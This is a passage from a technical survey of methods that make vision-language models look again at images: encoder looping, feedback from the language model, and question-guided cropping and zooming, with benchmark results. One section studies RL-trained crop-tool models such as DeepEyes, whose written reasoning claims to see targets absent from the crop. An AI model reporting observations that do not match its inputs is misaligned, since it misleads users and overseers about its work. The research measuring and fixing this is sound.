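Ye and colleagues removed the question by replacing its vector with zeros in both training and testing. As with TIE, most of the gain might remain with a generic query at test time. If so, the question would help the layers learn how to loop during training more than it would direct each loop. A test with the wrong question, which TIE also lacks, would help show whether this is the case.

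LoopLook and AdaLoop report different results on whether looping helps when the encoder doesn't receive the question. The tasks may explain this, because a maze needs several steps of processing regardless of the question, while an ordinary photograph contains many things that extra processing could bring out, and which of them matter depends on the question. Another difference is that the modulation could still adapt to each image in LoopLook's question-free version but not in AdaLoop's.

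The two also differ on which layers to loop. Ye and colleagues prefer a group of middle-to-late encoder layers with similar internal representations, and looping a span that crossed the boundary between two such groups lowered the score by 5.3 points. Han and colleagues got their largest gain from early layers and a smaller but clear gain from a span that crossed a boundary. Even in LoopLook, an early span scored only 1.3 points below the preferred one, so the best position is still uncertain.

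### When LoopLook loops more, and what it costs

The exit gate allowed more loops on harder tests, with an average of 2.62 on V* and 1.28 on POPE. It also allowed more loops for blurrier images. On MMStar, the average was 2.3 loops for images of about 50,000 pixels and 1.6 for images of 450,000. Ye and colleagues compare this to people looking again when something is unclear.

Looping can't restore detail lost when an image is shrunk. On MMStar, LoopLook beat the original model by 6.3 points at 50,000 pixels, 3.7 at 200,000 and 5.8 at 450,000, so its lead didn't grow steadily as resolution fell. On the fine-detail questions alone, the leads were 12.4, 4.4 and 14.0 points.

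Letting a learned gate choose the number of loops saved computation without raising accuracy much. With the same trained model, the gate ran 1.89 loops on average and scored 68.5 on the three-benchmark average, compared with 67.9 for always running two loops and 69.1 for always running four.

The delay before the first word of an answer rose by 6.5% with images of 300,000 pixels, from 67.2 to 71.6 milliseconds, and by 5.1% with larger images. The encoder is a small part of the model, and generating the rest of the answer took as long as before.

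These figures are for one question per image. For twenty questions about one photograph, LoopLook can reuse the first 17 layers, but for each question it runs the looped layers 1.89 times on average and then the last layer, for a total of about 570 layer computations. A question-blind encoder needs 32.

### Feedback from the language model

In AbSViT, AdaLoop and LoopLook, the question reaches the encoder as a fixed summary. The language model could supply richer feedback, because it combines the question with the visual tokens in its layers. Galatolo, Cumbal and colleagues (2026) try this in *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots*. They run the model once, take the language model's final-layer vectors at the visual token positions, pass them through a small trained network and add the result to the image patches. The encoder then runs again, and the language model answers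 from both the old and the new visual tokens.

Galatolo and colleagues note that the order of the prompt determines whether the feedback contains the question. If the image comes first, the causal mask keeps the question out of the vectors that return to the encoder, so the feedback can't adapt the image processing to the question. The team tried both orders during development.

The results were mixed. On a test of recognising what a person near a robot intends, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 34.0% to 37.0%, which is 11 more correct answers out of 376. Gemma 3 improved from 20.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, to 31.7%. In simulated navigation, Qwen ended slightly closer to its goal and Gemma slightly further away.

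Lobals, short for "look back in the latent space", skips the vision encoder and needs no training. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, run some of the language model's layers a second time for every token of the answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 language-model layers, each token goes through these steps:

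1. The model runs as usual, and Lobals records how much attention the current token pays to the visual tokens in each layer from 8 to 35.
2. It picks the nine consecutive layers where this attention is highest in total.
3. It takes the current token's vector after layer 35, runs it through those nine layers again, and passes the result to the last layer, which predicts the next word.

Layers 8 to 35 can be repeated safely. When Yang and colleagues fed vectors back into earlier layers, the model could produce repeated symbols and fragments of text. Repeating layers within the safe range changes the vector very little. The average cosine similarity before and after was 0.996, an angle of about five degrees, compared with 0.277 for layers 1 to 6.

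Lobals raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 69.0% to 69.9% on RealWorldQA, from 63.6% to 64.2% on MMStar and from 79.0% to 82.3% on MMVP, counting each question separately. The model reached the same improved scores on RealWorldQA and MMVP when the layers were chosen at random from the safe range instead of by their attention to the image, so almost any extra computation in that range seems to help it about equally. The choice of layers mattered more for the 2-billion-parameter version, where random layers lowered the RealWorldQA score from 63.9% to 63.5% and Lobals raised it to 64.7%.

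Lobals does not pass information from the question to the image tokens. It re-runs only the current token and stores no new keys or values in the cache, so the image tokens keep the keys and values from the original pass, which contain nothing from the question when the image comes first. The current token does have access to the question, and during the second run it gives 51.7% of its attention to the image tokens. The model therefore rereads the image tokens in light of the question, but the feedback stays within the language model and does not reach visual processing.

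Re-running layers for every word also adds computation and slows the model down. Yang and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-VL-8B needs 1.28 times the usual computation, but the measured time per answer was 1.70 times the usual.

A model can instead include the loop from the start of training. *LoopVL* (2026) repeatedly updates one combined state for image and text, and it outperforms a range of similar-sized and larger models without loops. Its attention to the image shifts sharply between loops. The models also differ in how they were trained, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain depends on the question steering the visual part of the state.

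Repeating the image and question in the prompt, as Abhinandan and colleagues did, also gives a second pass without changing the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Replay Before You Reply*. The average score over 12 benchmarks rose for all nine open and three proprietary models they tested, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 5.6 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-Vision. They also report that the question guides where the second copy of the image attends, which fits goal-directed feedback. But replacing the second copy with a blank image could also improve reasoning. A blank image has no details for the question to select, so that part of the benefit must come from the additional tokens, which give the model more places to combine what it has already taken from the real image and the question.

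## Cropping, zooming and encoding the image again

Looping can't restore detail lost in shrinking an image, but the original file still contains it. A system can therefore leave the encoder question-blind and use the question to decide which part of the original to encode next. The language model then receives

$$V = [\,P(E(I)),\; P(E(I_b))\,], \qquad b = f(I, x)$$

where $b$ is a box chosen from the question $x$ and a first look at the image, and $I_b$ is the part of the image inside that box, resized to fill the encoder's input. The encoder $E$ is the same both times and never receives the question.

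### How many patches a small sign covers

Suppose a traveller photographs a railway station at 4,000 × 3,000 pixels and asks which platform the next train leaves from. The sign with the answer is 200 × 100 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 pads the photograph to a square and shrinks it to 336 × 336, which multiplies every length by 0.084. The sign becomes 16.8 × 8.4 pixels. The model divides the image into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so the sign's area is 1.2 × 0.6 patches, or 0.72 of one patch.

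If the system instead cuts a 400 × 400 square around the sign and resizes it to 336 × 336, lengths shrink only to 0.84 of their original size. The sign is then 168 × 84 pixels and covers 12 × 6 = 72 patches, a hundred times as many as before. This takes one more run of the encoder and adds 576 visual tokens. A tighter crop of 200 × 200 would spread the sign over 288 patches, but enlarging the sign beyond its original size adds no information.

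The alternative is to encode the whole photograph at close to full resolution, which takes 12 × 9 = 108 tiles and 62,208 visual tokens, compared with 1,152 for an overview and one crop. The tiles can be reused for every later question. If each new question needs its own crop, the two approaches use the same number of visual tokens after about 107 questions. This count leaves out any text the model writes while choosing where to crop, which can change the comparison a great deal.

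### V* and its benchmark

Wu and Xie (2023) built an early system of this kind and gave both its search procedure and their paper the name V*. The system has a 7-billion-parameter language model and an encoder that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. The language model first judges whether it can answer from the overview. If it can't, it lists the objects it needs to examine, and a second model searches for each one:

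1. The search model tries to locate the object in the current view. It produces a box with a confidence score, and a heatmap of promising places.
2. If the confidence is high, the system crops the object and the search ends.
3. If the confidence is low but the heatmap has a clear peak, the heatmap guides the search. Without a clear peak, the model names the likeliest place for such an object and makes a heatmap of that place instead.
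4. The system divides the view into four equal pieces, making all the cuts in one direction if the view is very long and thin. It ranks them by the heatmap and repeats the procedure on each piece in turn, until it finds the object or the pieces become too small.

The language model then answers from the overview, the crops and their coordinates.

Three rounds of division would cut the station photograph into pieces of 500 × 375 pixels. The search model processes four views if the heatmap is right every time, but all 85 (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) if the object isn't there. In Wu and Xie's tests, successful searches took 4.65 steps on average, compared with 6.62 when the model searched the pieces of each size in a fixed order, so the guidance cut the number of steps by about 30%.

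Their benchmark, also usually called V*, has 191 photographs averaging 2,246 × 1,582 pixels. Of the questions, 115 ask about an attribute of an object, such as its colour, and 76 ask how two objects are placed relative to each other. Random guessing scores 36.0%, and people scored 99.0%. Wu and Xie's system scored 75.4%, GPT-4V 55.0% and LLaVA-1.5 48.7%.

The best control, a model with the same structure and training data that answered without searching, scored 45.0%. Using an off-the-shelf object detector to pick the crops gave 62.3% or 62.8%, depending on the detector. More than half of the search method's gain over the control therefore came from encoding a crop at all, and the rest from finding better crops. The search averaged six seconds per object.

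Scores have risen a great deal since then. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.7% for OpenAI's o3, which can manipulate images while it reasons. A model with only 4 billion parameters reached 94.2%, or 11 wrong answers out of 191, using the zooming method in *Q-Zoom* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark therefore has little room left to separate strong models.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which doesn't crop, scored 71.2% in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 78.0% in the Q-Zoom tests. Limiting it to 576 visual tokens in the Q-Zoom tests lowered its score to 64.4%. A method can appear to gain ten points or more only because the baseline was given a smaller image.

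### Attending to the right place and still answering wrongly

A model might miss a small sign because it can't find the sign or because it can't make out what is written there. Only the second problem is sure to improve with more pixels. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tried to separate the two using TextVQA, where they could find the box around the text that answers each question. They compared ordinary answers with answers the model gave when it also received an enlarged crop of that box. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

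| Model | Small text, whole image | Small text, crop added | Large text, whole image | Large text, crop added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

Small text covers less than 0.5% of the image, and large text at least 5%. Cropping helped most when the text was small, which is strong evidence that size itself causes errors. But the crop also shows the model where the answer is and removes everything around it. That probably explains much of the improvement on large text, which the model could already see fairly well. Outlining the box on the original image, without enlarging it, would show how much of the gain comes from showing the model where to look.

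To find out where the models were already attending, the researchers measured the attention from the position where the answer begins to each part of the image. Some parts attract attention whatever the prompt, so they divided each measurement by the attention the same part received when the prompt was just "Write a general description of the image." They then compared the total inside the box containing the answer with the average for all boxes of the same size. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four open models, and about as high when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

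They conclude that models attend to the right region but fail to make out the detail. A ratio above 1 is only modest evidence of this, since a model could attend somewhat more than average to the right sign and still attend most to another one. A stronger test is whether crops chosen from this attention improve the answers.

ViCrop needs no training. It takes the attention map from one layer, slides windows of several sizes over it, and keeps the window that stands out most from its surroundings. It then crops that part of the image, encodes it and adds the new visual tokens to the original ones. With LLaVA-1.5, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*. It rose only from 60.5% to 61.0% on GQA, whose questions mostly concern large objects. On a GPU, finding the crop took 1.16 seconds, about as long as generating seven words of the answer.

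The gain on V* depended on dividing each image into blocks smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and computing attention separately in each. V* images are so large that shrinking one to LLaVA's input size can erase the target object altogether, and a crop chosen from that overview can't help much. With a single shrunken overview, LLaVA's accuracy reached only 47.6%. Dividing the image isn't always an improvement, though, as InstructBLIP did better without the blocks under two of the three versions of ViCrop.

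### PS3 chooses patches

Two designers of the feedback model AbSViT, Baifeng Shi and Trevor Darrell, later worked on an encoder that selects separate patches instead of a box. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Scaling Vision Pre-Training to 4K Resolution*. The encoder is called PS3, and VILA-HD is the vision-language model built on it. VILA-HD processes an image as follows:

1. PS3 shrinks the image to 378 × 378 pixels and encodes it as a grid of 27 × 27 patches. The language model reads the result together with the question.
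2. The language model's final vector for the last token of the question becomes a search vector. PS3 compares it with the features at each position of the overview, and with features from a small, cheap network that scans the image at 1,512 × 1,512 pixels. The average of the two comparisons gives each position a score.
3. PS3 also resizes the image to 756, 1,512 and 3,780 pixels on a side, which gives grids of 54 × 54, 108 × 108 and 270 × 270 patches. It takes the highest-scoring patches from each grid and encodes them together, using the same network as for the overview. These patches can also attend to the overview's stored keys and values.
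4. The language model receives the new visual tokens after the question and writes its answer.

The three finer grids have 87,480 patches in all, which would become 21,870 visual tokens after merging. VILA-HD usually selects 18% of them. The question never enters the encoder, but it slightly affects the features, because the selected patches attend to one another and each patch's vector depends on which others were selected for that question.

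PS3 also had to learn to encode such fine detail. Matching whole 4K images with captions, as SigLIP does with small images, would take an enormous amount of computation, so Shi, Li and colleagues matched local regions with their own captions. They used 75 million images and 282 million regions, and estimate that this approach cut the computation by a factor of 79. They also used the boxes around the regions to train PS3 to select patches for a given text.

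For the same number of tokens, selecting patches from higher resolutions gives better results than using every patch at a lower one. Averaged over seven benchmarks, VILA-HD scored 56.2% with every patch at 756 pixels and 58.2% with an equal number of tokens selected from resolutions up to 1,512 pixels. The gain was smaller at higher resolutions, from 63.2% with every patch up to 1,512 pixels to 63.9% with a similar number selected from resolutions up to 3,780 pixels.

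One reason for the small gain is that few benchmarks need such high resolution. The team checked examples by hand and found that most questions, including those in V*, can be answered at around 1,000 pixels, so they wrote 4KPro, a test whose questions require the full 4K image. VILA-HD scored 74.2% and took 1.91 seconds per question, while Qwen2-VL, which encodes the whole image, scored 71.0% and took 3.61 seconds. The speed advantage is more reliable than the accuracy lead, which would be two questions if the test has 62, a size that fits all the published 4KPro scores.

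### Q-Zoom decides whether to zoom

Many questions don't need a second look. On four benchmarks of documents and detailed photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 83.1% with up to 2,048 visual tokens and still 76.5% with up to 512. Q-Zoom adds a step that decides whether to zoom at all:

1. The image enters at low resolution, and the first 18 layers of the language model process it together with the question.
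2. A gate, built from a retrained copy of the next three layers, uses the question's last token to estimate the probability that more detail is needed. If the probability is low, the model carries on through its remaining layers and answers.
3. If it is high, a second retrained copy of those three layers scores every visual token against the question's last token. The system draws the smallest box around the high-scoring area.
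4. The system crops that box from the original image, encodes it and inserts the new tokens between the overview and the question. Nothing before the crop has changed, so the overview's keys and values can stay in the cache.

The training labels come from the model itself. For the gate, the researchers ran the model on the same question at increasing resolutions and kept the cases where its answers changed from wrong to right. For the region finder, they cleaned up the model's own attention maps. Training on 50,000 of these automatic labels worked as well as training on 68,000 annotated boxes (78.1% and 78.0% on average), which supports the idea that models can roughly locate the relevant region. Raw attention is still imprecise, though. On high-resolution benchmarks with a limit of 576 tokens, the plain model averaged 52.5%, crops taken straight from raw attention gave 56.1%, and the trained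 region finder gave 66.7%.

The paper's headline speed-up of 4.39 times compares Q-Zoom at 576 tokens with the plain model at 4,096 tokens. Q-Zoom was also more accurate in this comparison (66.7% against 64.2%). With the same token limit, Q-Zoom is slower than the plain model because it does extra work. The next table gives averages over four high-resolution benchmarks. Thyme is a model that reasons in words and writes code to crop images.

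| Base model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No cropping | 37.3 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViCrop | 41.0 | 0.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Q-Zoom | 46.7 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No cropping | 64.2 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Thyme | 71.2 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Q-Zoom | 72.3 | 0.86 |

ViCrop is slow because it runs the language model extra times to get its attention maps, and Thyme is slow because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The gate saved time mainly on documents, where it raised the relative speed from 0.63 to 0.81 and lowered accuracy by half a point. On the high-resolution benchmarks, it sent most questions on to the zooming step and saved almost no time.

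### Models that call a crop tool while reasoning

A language model can also choose where to crop by writing some reasoning and then the coordinates of a box. A program returns the crop as new visual tokens, and the model continues reasoning, perhaps cropping again. OpenAI made this approach well known with o3 in 2025 under the name "thinking with images". Zheng and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't disclose how it works, so the detailed evidence comes from open models.

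DeepEyes is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that learned to crop images through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model could crop up to six times per question. It earned a reward for a correct answer and a bonus if it had also cropped at least once. Without the bonus, it soon stopped cropping. The training set excluded questions that the original model always or never got right. For questions about fine detail, it included only those the original model could answer when given the correct crop.

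Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 90.1% on V*, but most of that gain didn't come from cropping. Zheng and colleagues trained a second version on the same questions that could reason only in words. HR-Bench, the other test in this table, has very large images with small objects in them. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
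| Reinforcement learning, words only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with crops (DeepEyes) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

On V*, cropping added three correct answers out of 191. It mattered much more on the 8K images, probably because of their size. Each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL covers 28 × 28 pixels, so 4,096 tokens cover about 3.2 million. An average V* image has 3.6 million pixels and nearly fits within that, while a 7,680 × 4,320 image has 33 million and must be shrunk to about a tenth of its pixels.

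Even on 8K images, DeepEyes gains little accuracy from cropping. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested DeepEyes and two similar models, PixelReasoner and CodeV, with and without the crop tool. The models cropped on more than 94% of questions, but the tool improved accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it. DeepEyes gained 1.4 points from it on HR-Bench 8K. The gap between DeepEyes and the words-only version was much larger, at 11.8 points, which suggests that crops helped mostly during training, by teaching the model to make better use of the whole image. Similarly, TIE's encoder kept most of its gain from training with questions when it later received a generic query.

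Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the models' written reasoning matched the crops they received. They replaced the first crop on each V* question either with one centred on the target or with a random one that didn't contain it, and recorded whether the model's next step reported seeing the target:

| Model | Reports a target that is absent (%) | Misses a target that is present (%) |
|---|---|---|
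| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 8.7 |

DeepEyes almost always reported finding the target, whatever the crop showed. CodeV, whose training rewards it for cropping the correct region, almost always reported that the target was missing. The crops are therefore misleading as explanations of these models' answers.

The likely cause is training on questions that the model can answer without zooming. A correct answer to such a question earns the reward however the model interprets the crop. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and its rate of reporting absent targets rose from 51.7% to 100%.

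The paper's own model, FaithTwI, trains only on questions that its current version answers clearly better with the correct crop than without it. As the model improves, easier questions drop out. It also earns an extra reward for answering without the crop tool when it can reliably do so. FaithTwI matched DeepEyes' original 90.1% on V* and scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, where removing the tool lowered accuracy to 71.5%. That 5.8-point drop is a fair estimate of how much cropping while answering helps on very large images.

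A model can also gain some of the benefit of zooming during training, then answer without cropping. ZwZ-7B was trained on zoomed images but answers from the whole image alone. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it scored 88.5% on V* and 73.3% on HR-Bench 8K, ahead of most of the models that crop. Zooming still helped when Shi, Pei and colleagues applied Q-Zoom to the same model, raising its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 65.4% to 79.4% with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

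### Questions that a crop cannot answer

Cropping to a single region helps less when a question concerns the whole image or parts of it that are far apart. ViCrop, which chooses one region, helped least with counting and with relations between objects. Q-Zoom draws one box around everything relevant. If someone asks whether a station clock is to the left of an exit sign at the opposite end of the hall, the crop covers nearly the whole photograph and hardly enlarges anything. On V*, Q-Zoom improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 9.6 points on questions about one object's attributes and by 4.0 points on questions about two objects' relative positions, although the 4.0-point gain amounts to only three questions.

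Dense pages are a problem for any method that selects a small part of the image. When VILA-HD used 20% of the patches instead of all of them, at resolutions up to 1,512 pixels, its accuracy fell by 2.0 points on TextVQA, where the answer is usually in one place, and by 12.9 points on DocVQA. So the documents that lose the most accuracy when the model uses few tokens are also the hardest to summarise with a few crops. Wu and Xie's system had a similar weakness with diagrams, where it often searched for parts it had never learned to locate.

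A system that starts with the wrong region has to detect the error and choose another region, which takes another round of reasoning and encoding. FaithTwI can take up to eight turns per question, and its training includes examples of recovering from a bad crop as well as questions that can't be answered from the image. These unanswerable questions make up only 7.5% of its reinforcement-learning data, but training without them lowered its accuracy on HaloQuest, a test of whether models invent things that aren't in the image, from 70.7% to 31.7%.
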